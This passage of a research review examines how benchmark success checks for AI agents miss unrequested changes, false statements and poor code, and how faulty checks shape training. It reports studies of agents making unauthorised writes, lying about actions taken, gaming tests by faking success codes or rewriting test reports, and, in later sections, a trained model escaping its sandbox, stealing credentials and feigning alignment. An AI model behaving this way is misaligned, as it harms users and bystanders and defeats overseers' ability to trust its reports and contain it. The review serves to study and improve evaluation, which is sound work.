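The nine WorkArena omissions that passed were harmless because the form contained the requested value by default, so every confirmed false positive was an unrequested change. This contrast partly reflects the method, since Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checks' source code and knew where to look. Abrich also runs a company that develops tools for verifying the effects of automated actions. Abrich describes a separate audit in which Sun altered saved final states in three benchmarks and found a similar pattern. The checks rejected 100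 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they passed were all collateral changes.

Hand-written edits show that a loophole exists but not how often it affects agents' attempts. AppWorld's published attempts from 2024 provide limited evidence on this. Of 249 attempts that created a payment request, 29 made the same call twice, and 6 of those left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed their tests, 9 of them partly because those tasks do count new requests. No known attempt has earned an undeserved pass by repeating the call.

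### How often agents change more than they should

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured unrequested changes by real agents. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with an authorised set, which lists the writes that the user's request permits. The paper defines collateral damage as whatever the agent wrote outside that set:

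collateral damage = writes made − (authorised writes ∪ routine bookkeeping)

The only bookkeeping it allows is marking a message as read when the agent has also done something else with it, such as replying.

To score an attempt, a program extracts the successful writes from the log and replays them in order on a copy of the starting data. It checks whether the result meets the goal, then separately checks each write against the authorised set. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software timeout, which also has an open support ticket. Four of the eleven models tested met the goal by replying to the client, but also added a comment to the ticket that nobody had asked for.

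The program can work from the log because each write in the simulated environment has a known, repeatable effect. It would miss some changes in a system like the ServiceNow copy that Gupta and colleagues studied, where hidden rules made further changes that never appeared in the agent's calls.

The eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each attempted every task once, for 2,211 attempts. They reached the goal in 89.2% of attempts, and 12.8% of those successes also included an unauthorised write.

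The 12.8% figure overstates what an ordinary success check would accept. In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but there are two. The agent should ask which one, so no write is authorised and there is no final state to check. The benchmark therefore counts every attempt at these tasks as a success. Agents wrote something without asking in 192 of the 495 attempts, and these 192 make up about three quarters of the successes with unauthorised writes. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successes (60 of 1,477) included unauthorised writes, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 6.4%.

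Every task contains a deliberate trap, such as a look-alike email or a linked ticket, so even 4.1% is not a rate for everyday office work. The comparison between models is more informative. A check of the goal alone would rate DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 as equally good, since they reached it about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

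SABench measures whether a write was authorised, not whether it did harm, so an extra comment on an internal ticket counts the same as an email to the wrong customer. Counting only writes visible outside the workplace lowers the share of all attempts with collateral damage from 15.2% to 7.6%. People also disagree about what a request permits. Three annotators judged 106 writes and reached a clear majority on only 78. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those.

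A check that measures only whether the goal was met can also count caution as failure. In a follow-up test on 115 of the riskier tasks, three models were told to ask before any write that was visible outside the workplace or affected something the user had not named. Attempts with collateral damage fell by 52–71%, but the share of attempts that met the goal also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points, and a success check would record only the drop in goals met.

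Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, traced such misses to particular database columns. In one simulated business task, an agent must stop and wait for an advisory board to approve a change to a computer system. The benchmark checks whether an incident has been reopened and whether the change request still has its original status. Khurdi compared the whole database before and after each attempt. In 20 attempts by the three models reserved for the main test, the agent made damaging changes that the task did not authorise, and the benchmark passed 18 of those attempts. In those 18, the agent left the status alone and edited something else, such as the description or the implementation plan.

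Across all the models reported for this task, the benchmark passed 19 of 39 damaging attempts. The rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, since Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage. The check passed these attempts because they left the status unchanged. In the full set of published results, it failed all 37 damaging attempts that changed the status and passed all 21 that did not.

Khurdi also tried to grade the severity of each change by assigning it a fixed rating based on the tool that made it. One agent reassigned 189 unrelated customer cases in a single attempt and was still rated "low", because the rating doesn't depend on how many records change.

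*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* provides some evidence in the other direction, reporting that writes its tasks didn't ask for were rare. Its command-line agent made 3.3 writes per task, compared with 1.2 for an agent with ready-made tools, but most of the difference came from retries. Each task used a single platform and a single session, which limits the possible side effects. The paper also notes that counting unrequested changes properly would require checks for their absence, which it did not have.

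### Checks that miss part of the requested work

The checks that Abrich tested caught every harmful omission, but many other checks miss some. Zhang and colleagues built attempts they knew were right or wrong and ran them through the official checks of six benchmarks. They made many of the wrong attempts by removing a step from a reference solution or changing one value slightly. The table covers the five benchmarks that use programmed checks.

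| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Faulty checks |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 33 pass some attempts with a missing step or a slightly wrong value; in 24 more, doing nothing passes the database comparison |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 82 | 27 pass a wrong attempt or fail a correct one |
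| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 pass a wrong result |
| TB-Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 39 | 3 pass a wrong result |

In one data-processing task from Agents' Last Exam, the check compares five totals but not the customer assigned to each transaction. A solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks.

These faults concern the postcondition, so they are easier to repair than gaps in the frame condition. The author can read in the request that transactions belong to customers and add a test for it. Zhang and colleagues did not plant side effects of the kind Abrich studied, so their counts don't show how many of these checks would accept one.

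Stricter checks can reject good work. Veritas is mainly meant to have a language model write checks automatically, and these checks tend to be too strict, whereas the official ones tend to be too lenient. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. An author who adds rules against every imaginable side effect runs a similar risk.

### Faults in the simulated tools

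A state check also depends on the simulated tools working as described. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the documentation of 34 tools in four benchmarks with what the tools do. They confirmed seven tool defects and one fault in a benchmark's grading.

The tool for cancelling flights in tau2-bench has a defect that leaves cancelled seats occupied. The database comparison cannot detect this because the reference solution uses the same tool. If the agent cancels the customer's trip, her brother's seat stays blocked in the simulation, but the attempt can still match the reference exactly.

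Another defect affects the telecom company's tool for adding mobile data. The documentation says the phone line must be active, but the code that enforces this is disabled. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 attempts that suspend a line, add data to it (which bills the customer) and then reactivate it. The benchmark gave all of them full reward, then failed them all once the tool was repaired. This shows that the check would accept such attempts, but it doesn't measure how often agents make them. None of the benchmark's own reference solutions trigger the defect.

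The clearest case is MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system. When an agent submits a new entry for a patient, the software replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but it writes nothing. The grader treats that reply as evidence that the write happened and checks the contents of the request. The paper describes this simplification, but the agent's instructions do not mention it. The score measures whether the agent sent a correct request. Because requests never change the records, there is no final state to check for unrequested changes.

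## Quality and conduct that a passed check does not measure

A check that caught every unrequested write would still not measure the quality of the work or the agent's conduct. A program can pass its tests and be hard to maintain. An airline agent can leave the database in the correct state but tell the customer something false.

### Working code that maintainers reject

Maintainers of open-source software projects decide which proposed code changes (patches) to merge. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. All but 31 of the AI patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

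Maintainers differ in taste, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with a 34% merge rate scores 50%. This adjustment narrowed the average gap between the models' test scores and their lower merge rates from 35 percentage points to 24. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

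The maintainers rejected patches that did not fix the problem, broke other code, or were poorly written, for example because they were long-winded or did not follow the project's conventions. Better tests could catch many of the first two faults, which get through when tests check the postcondition or the frame condition incompletely. Only the third fault concerns the quality of the code itself, so the 24 points overstate how much a thorough test of behaviour would still miss. Poor quality became a more common reason for rejection as models improved. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the main change was that patches that would have failed the tests now passed them, but the code was poor.

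METR also tried a lower standard, because the maintainers had rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted and may have been too strict. It counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models still scored only roughly half as high as they did on the tests.

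METR does not conclude that the models could not write mergeable patches. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise a patch after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The issues were old, so reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches. Reviewers also could not run the projects' usual automated checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

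No one appears to have repeated this comparison with 2026 models, but some newer benchmarks build maintainers' standards into the score. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers write grading criteria for tasks in their own projects. A patch that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero. The criteria include ordinary tests, limits on which files the patch may change, and a requirement that the agent's own tests fail on the unrepaired code, which shows that those tests detect the problem.

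One task is to write a function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that used the function only for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output is identical to a correct solution's. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of the long warning will go there. The maintainer classed this as a blocking fault, though no test of the program's current output could detect it.

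Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reported in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on the harder version of the benchmark. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), which also includes criteria for what a maintainer would refuse, reported 67.3% and 63.7% for the same two models on 100 tasks selected for difficulty. So current models still often miss maintainers' standards on hard tasks. These scores don't show how large METR's gap is now, because a patch can get zero for broken code as well as for bad design.

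### Tests that reject valid work

Tests can also fail good work. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

The most common fault was a test that passed only one implementation. In a task from the pylint project, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", but that name does not appear in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests required work beyond the task description. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

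OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests required unstated details and could fail correct work, while others covered so little of the request that incomplete work could pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, low test coverage was the human reviewers' most common complaint.

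METR's maintainers found far fewer unfair failures. They reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and accepted a patch for only one of them. The two findings are compatible. With 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are more likely. A test can also be too strict for some correct solutions without rejecting the patches METR's maintainers reviewed. Undeserved passes and undeserved failures partly cancel in a benchmark's average, but each of those individual scores is still wrong.

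### Faults that appear when the code changes

Maintainability is how easy the code will be to change later. A reviewer can try to predict it from the finished files, but the test runs before anyone has had to do the extra work that hard-to-maintain code causes.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests some of that later work. Agents build a program and then extend their own code over several rounds of new requirements, with 196 rounds in total across 36 problems. In one problem, the agent writes a code-search tool for Python files and later has to add support for five other languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout the program has to rewrite much of it.

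One of their measures, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. Each function has a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total function weight that is in functions with more than ten paths. Across models up to GPT-5.5, it rose in 77% of runs. Telling agents to write clean code improved their initial code but did not slow the decline. The share of rounds in which the program passed even the core tests fell from 65% at the start to 36% at the end. The paper does not show that erosion caused these failures, and later requirements may have been harder.

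*SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's compiler patch deleted an interface that the specification required. The tests passed because an internal fallback happened to catch the resulting error, but later work needed the interface.

Evidence from real projects is less worrying. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked merged patches from five coding agents for 90 days. Developers reverted 11.5% of patches written by people, compared with 6.1% from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% from Cognition's Devin. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate, and no agent's code needed more follow-up commits per changed line than human code.

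These patches date from December 2024 to July 2025. Maintainers merged about 71% of the agents' patches in the sample, so the result mostly describes code that a maintainer chose to accept. It is weak evidence about code that has only passed tests, which is what an agent gets rewarded for in training.

Later outcomes are also hard to measure, because the result can depend on a statistical choice even with months of real history. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed how long 854,139 lines of code lasted before someone modified them, and varied the method in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises lasted at least as long as human code in nearly every version of the analysis. For Devin, which works alone, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed earlier modification when each line counted as independent evidence, but only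 3 did when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

### Passes that hide a violation

A check of the final database gives the same score to any two attempts that leave the database in the same state, even if the agents told their customers different things. Comparing more tables cannot reveal that difference. Tau-bench also searches the messages for required facts, but a message that contains them passes this search even if it also contains a false statement.

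Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases in tau-bench. They call a pass a "corrupt success" if the agent reached the correct result but broke a rule or misinformed the user on the way. Their method, procedure-aware evaluation, has four consistency checks:

- *Policy compliance* compares the company's rules with what the agent did. One agent offered a $100 certificate to a customer who was not eligible for it.
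- *Policy faithfulness* compares the rules with what the agent said about them. One agent invented a 48-hour window for free cancellation.
- *Execution consistency* compares the agent's claims about its actions with its tool calls. Several agents agreed to transfer a customer to a human and never made the call.
- *Data faithfulness* compares the facts the agent reported with the tools' replies. One agent quoted a total of $282 when the replies implied $542.

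Two further criteria are whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. A pass counts as clean only if it meets all six criteria.

| Model and domain | Passed the benchmark | Passed and met all six criteria | Share of passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
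| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The extra criteria change the ranking. In the retail tasks, Mistral's model beats Kimi on the benchmark's own score but clearly loses to it when violations are counted. In the airline tasks, between 54% and 69% of each model's violations fell under the three checks on what the agent said, which a database comparison cannot assess.

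In one airline attempt, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her membership as "regular". When she asked for someone more senior, it transferred her to a human colleague with a note that began by calling her a Gold member. The attempt earned full reward because the correct outcome was an unchanged database. The colleague may now pay compensation because of a false fact in a professional-looking summary.

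### How much the judge affects the estimate

GPT-5 judged the attempts using the policy, the task's expected outcome and the full transcript. Requiring six verdicts makes a false alarm more likely. A judge that wrongly failed 5% of clean attempts on each criterion, independently, would flag 26% of them on at least one of the six, which is about the rate for GPT-5.

Cao and colleagues largely rule this out for the airline tasks. They read all 131 passes that the judge had flagged there and confirmed 124 as real violations. Removing the other seven lowers GPT-5's share from 27% to 25% and Mistral's from 78% to about 74%. For retail, they have only a random sample of 150 judgements from the study, of which they confirmed 89%, so those figures are less certain. They also did the checking themselves, starting from cases already marked as violations, which makes agreement more likely.

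This checking did not cover the passes that the judge left unflagged. Judges often believe what an agent says about its own work, so the judge probably missed some false statements, and the true share may be higher. GPT-5 also graded its own attempts. If it tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, part of its lead over the other two models comes from the grading.

The larger uncertainty is about severity, because a false statement about someone's insurance counts the same as an unnecessary transfer. Some violations are very small. In one tau2-bench attempt that received full reward, the tool used in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) flagged four subjective or overly polite phrases and four messages that combined text with a tool call. It also flagged the agent for not checking that its two cancellations had gone through, which could matter much more. The 27–78%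 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often these 2025 models broke some rule while passing, but a poor guide to how often they did harm.

The benchmark can also fail an agent that followed the policy. In another case, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket, then offered the customer a new booking, which the policy allows. She accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation before the agent could make the booking. If the agent had made it, the database check would have failed the attempt because the task's author had not foreseen that change.

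### What closer inspection costs

Programs can check some rules of conduct if they receive the transcript as well as the final state. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 rules for a simulated flight-booking agent and checked 16 of them by program. A language model initially judged the other four, including the rule that the customer must explicitly confirm a booking before the agent makes it, but the researchers later rescored everything by program.

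A rule is only useful if the conversation tests it. A fixed set of scripted conversations exposed violations of 5% of the rules, while a model trained to play an awkward but plausible customer exposed 55%. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) also uses programs to check for forbidden actions and reports them separately from the outcome. Its language-model judge reads only the user's instruction and the agent's visible replies, so it cannot tell whether a reply contradicts what the tools returned.

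Experts are still needed to recognise much of what makes code maintainable or an explanation fair. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task turning their judgement into criteria, which can then be used to grade any number of attempts. Reading every attempt does not scale, since at five minutes each, the attempts in Beam's training would take one person more than 4,000 years of full-time work to read.

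Expert readers also miss what the text doesn't show. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 agent-written patches that maintainers had merged to make software faster. Nine brought no significant speedup or made the software slower. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the patch had done anything.

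## What errors in a success check teach the agent

When a success check wrongly passes an attempt, as AppWorld's tests did with one that made a duplicate payment request, the pass reinforces the side effect along with the rest of the attempt. Whether the agent learns to repeat the side effect depends on whether it raises the chance of passing, and on whether the check's errors are random or ones the agent can learn to trigger.

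### One group of eight attempts

Suppose an agent attempts a booking task eight times. Four attempts pass cleanly, two pass but also change something nobody asked for, and two fail. The rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The group-relative formula then gives these advantages:

pass: (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433 = +0.58

failure: (0 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433 = −1.73

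Passing runs with the side effect get the same +0.58 as clean ones, so failures become rarer but the side effect's share of the passes changes only by chance.

In the idealised model in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), the drift favours the most common of several equally rewarded routes. Each update strengthens a route in proportion to how often the agent takes it, so the most common one slowly crowds out the others. A side effect that initially occurs in a third of passing attempts would fade, while one that occurs in two thirds would spread to the rest, regardless of how much harm either causes.

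The picture changes if the route with the side effect passes more often. Suppose both failures came from attempts at the clean route, which therefore passed four times out of six. Its average advantage is

(4 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73) ÷ 6 = −0.19

while the route with the side effect still averages +0.58. The update now makes clean work less common, although it usually passes. This could happen with payment requests if the first one sometimes gets lost. An agent that sends every request twice would then leave fewer unsent, and a check that doesn't count requests would pass it more often. In the terms used earlier, indifference has become pressure.

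### Random errors

Rad and colleagues ask how inaccurate a check can be before training stops working. Their answer depends on two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of correct attempts that the check passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that it passes. The difference between them is called J:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

With group-relative updates, the average advantage of correct attempts exceeds that of wrong ones by J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the share of attempts that are wrong and η sets the size of the updates, p changes at the rate

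dp/dt = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

The right side is minus J times positive factors, so wrong attempts die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below. At zero, the check can't distinguish correct attempts from wrong ones, and the agent learns nothing. A check that passes 90% of correct attempts and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. Training against it takes longer than training against a perfect check but, in this model, eventually reaches the same accuracy. Rad and colleagues found the predicted change of direction at J = 0 when they trained a small language model to write Python and corrupted its rewards at random.

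Real training runs, however, have a budget and stop before "the end". *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), lists the scores from the Python experiment at J = 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrongly rejected programs and 14.6 when most were wrongly accepted ones, compared with 20.8 without errors. Models also differ in how many errors they tolerate. In another study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, close to the 76% it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

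### Errors that the agent can repeat

The theory's reassuring result for random errors doesn't extend to side effects, as the booking example shows. If the two attempts with a side effect count as wrong, the check passes all four correct attempts and two of the four wrong ones. J is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so wrong attempts should disappear. The two outright failures do disappear, but the check accepts all the wrong attempts that remain, so the false-positive rate rises to 1 and J falls to 0. Learning then stops while the agent still causes the side effect. Rad and colleagues do allow the rates to change during training, but their equation then gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

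Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of errors in a success check in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call errors random if the error rate is the same for all correct attempts and the same for all wrong ones, regardless of the question and answer. Errors are systematic if they depend on the question or answer, for instance on whether a particular word appears. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, and added one kind of error at a time to an otherwise perfect check. They used the error-free check to measure true accuracy throughout.

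| Error planted in the check | What the model learned to do | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Nothing unusual | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Avoid the mark | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Answer in Chinese (Qwen) or confuse the language detector with repeated words (OLMo) | A longer delay |
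| Accepts wrong answers that are close | Give approximate answers | Stalls below the level of clean training |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Open with the word, then work normally | Stalls below the level of clean training |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Write code and make up its output | Falls almost to zero |

In these tests, wrongly rejecting good work did little lasting damage because the models found another way to earn the reward, but wrongly accepting bad work did much more. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct check, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

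The last two errors have the same form, yet one was far more destructive. The models did not simply insert the word into an otherwise unchanged answer. They learned the whole way of answering that usually goes with it, and "python" goes with a program whose output the model had to invent. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average advantage that a perfect check would give to the answers containing it:

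C(t) = sum of true advantages of answers containing t ÷ number of those answers

They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases with a negative C led to collapse, while those with a positive C usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a positive C could still spread because they appeared alongside correct answers. Rare phrases with a negative C mostly disappeared before they did any harm.

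An error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the result. One of the errors that Egashira and colleagues planted made the check accept answers within a margin on either side of the correct one. When they kept only the upper or only the lower half of that margin, the check made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed every answer in one direction.

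Using an accurate check some of the time helped. Using it on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse took one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The accurate check didn't penalize the word itself, so this doesn't show that an unrequested change would survive as well. Training would discourage such changes if the check failed them even occasionally, but not if the check was accurate only about the requested work.

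These results come from small models doing arithmetic, with errors that researchers chose. The evidence on naturally faulty checks in Gupta and Joshi's survey supports them. In one study, an AI judge tended to approve answers that began like a piece of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". But models don't exploit every loophole. In another study, programming tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward, but the number of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps and accuracy on new problems did not suffer. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also point out that there is no theory for errors of this kind comparable to the one for random errors, and that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.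 The checks used for agents, they add, have been audited but not studied in training.

### Exploited checks in agent training

Some reports from agent developers partly fill that gap. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks, built at Meta, on a simulated phone with twelve apps. Its check compares every change the agent makes with a list of expected changes. The number of calls to each tool must match, which rules out many side effects, and details such as an email's ID must match exactly. A language model judges the parts that can vary, such as the wording of a message.

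That judge was the weak point. In the search tasks, the agent is only expected to send the user a message with the answer. During reinforcement learning, the agent began filling this message with increasingly complex code. In one example, it says it will name the person with whom the user has the most appointments, then writes convoluted nested conditions and never gives a name. The judge had all the evidence and still passed the message, so fuller records would not have helped.

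Froger and colleagues added a check of the message's style and report that it stopped the exploit. On 450 attempts that people had labelled, 99% of their check's passes were correct. Those attempts came from agents running the benchmark with various models, so the figure doesn't measure how reliable the check would be on another agent trained to satisfy it. The successful follow-up training is better evidence, but the paper gives no numbers for it.

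Other training environments have much weaker checks. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 read the instructions, setup and tests for each task in TMax, a public collection of more than 14,000 artificial command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 found a fault in over 60% of the tasks, and in 40% the main fault was a test that an agent could pass without doing the work. One task asks for a script that reads several configuration files and writes a report. The test only looks for the expected lines in the report and never runs the script, so an agent could pass by typing those lines in by hand.

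These labels from GPT-5.4 are uncertain and may be too lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed a sample without seeing the labels, and it agreed on 94 of the 105 tasks labeled faulty but only 6 of the 15 labeled sound.

Yao and colleagues then trained models on the roughly 3,500 tasks that passed their filter, less than 30% of the full collection. The improvement from reinforcement learning was on average 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another than with the full collection. Better checks are a plausible reason, but the filter also removed tasks with misleading instructions and tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, and the scores for the full collection came from its developers' own report.

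In an earlier run, Yao and colleagues trained an agent on a different collection of tasks, with half the reward for the share of tests passed and half for passing all of them. Training rewards and scores on similar tasks rose, but scores on other benchmarks fell. The agent had learned a shortcut, which was to pass some of the tests and then declare the task complete. When they started instead from a model that had imitated a wider range of work, the same reward improved performance on the other benchmarks. Their explanation is that an agent that can do the tasks has less need for the shortcut.

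Opportunities to cheat are common. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks, and the models succeeded on 22% of them.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

So far, the damage has stayed within the kind of task that the faulty check scored. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the damage spreads. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its earlier training. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where the cheats worked. One cheat ends the program with a success code before any test runs, and another rewrites the test report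 so that every test appears to pass.

The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming. It pretended to share its developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which adds a line to the training instructions saying that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it mostly didn't misbehave in other ways. The idea is that the model cheats because it has permission, so training doesn't teach it to misbehave more generally.

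Attempts to reproduce this with public models have given mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, reports that four models learned to cheat consistently when the instructions described the cheats, but their wider misbehaviour was uneven. In one test, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by inventing a violation by a human colleague. After this training, the Olmo models invented one in 18–27% of attempts, yet only about 3% of their answers to direct questions about their goals and values were misaligned. Inoculation made no measurable difference.

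Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so honest solutions would fail. The models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more misaligned. With inoculation, which gave the models permission to cheat, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as useful to developers. The model then spoke approvingly of cheating, but after reinforcement learning it scored worse, at 0.37 to 0.55.

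These experiments reinforced open cheating, which a model can recognise as cheating. A second payment request or an extra comment on a support ticket is less obviously wrong. If the spread to other behaviour depends on how the model interprets its own conduct, as the success of inoculation suggests, then rewarding such side effects should change its general behaviour less, though none of these studies tested that.

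Anthropic has since run a larger experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing those systems as real. It had never made an unauthorised attack before this training. Unlike the 2025 study, this one found no sabotage of research. The model misbehaved where there was a score to gain but seemed well aligned in tests without a clear grader, so ordinary alignment tests would probably have missed the misbehaviour.

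## Training environments without real people, stakes or lasting damage

Even a perfectly accurate success check can cover only what the training environment contains. Developers usually train agents in sandboxes, which are isolated copies or simulations of computer systems. Sandboxes leave out most of the people the same work would affect in a live system, and most of the consequences it would have there.

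### Why developers use sandboxes

AWS's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI*, a guide to Amazon's service for training agents, explains why to train agents away from live systems. Each training step in its example has 128 tasks with eight attempts at each, 1,024 attempts in total, and every attempt involves several tool calls. On a live system, an agent learning by trial and error would issue real refunds, delete real records and start processes that nobody intended. If one attempt in a hundred issued a wrong refund, the company would pay about ten wrong refunds before each update of the model.

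Live systems also make it hard to compute a fair reward. Their data keeps changing, so the same actions can earn different scores on different days.

The guide recommends a different kind of imitation for each kind of tool:

- Tools that only look things up return recorded replies.
- Tools that change something work on a private copy of the data. Software creates the copy at the start of each attempt and destroys it at the end, even if the attempt crashes.
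- Code and database queries really run, but in an isolated space.

It also says the same call should always return the same result, and the environment should match the company's real data formats and typical data, so that what the agent learns carries over to real work.

### What the environment leaves out

Each attempt starts from a clean copy, so no mistake outlasts the attempt that caused it. An agent that deletes a table of customers doesn't have to work without it the next day. Recorded replies arrive promptly and never vary, so the agent doesn't encounter the delayed requests that led agents to charge customers twice in Li's tests. Time doesn't pass, so the fictional airline's refunds never fall due, and bystanders such as the customer's brother can't react.

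A success check computes its score from what happened in the environment. If two attempts produce the same events there, any check gives them the same score, even if one would have stranded a passenger at a real airport.

A developer can still score the action that would have caused the harm. For example, a check could fail any attempt that cancels a passenger's seat without asking that passenger. But then someone has to foresee the harm and decide how much it should count, since the environment provides no information on either.

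### How a reset changes the best choice

Suppose an agent can do a task in two ways. The careful way succeeds 90% of the time. The risky way succeeds 95% of the time but has a 2% chance of wiping a database. Assume the check catches every wipe, so all the wipes are among the 5% of risky attempts that fail.

| | Careful way | Risky way |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in the sandbox | 0.90 | 0.95 |
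| Value if a wipe costs as much as 2.5 tasks are worth | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Value if a wipe costs as much as 50 tasks are worth | 0.90 | −0.05 |

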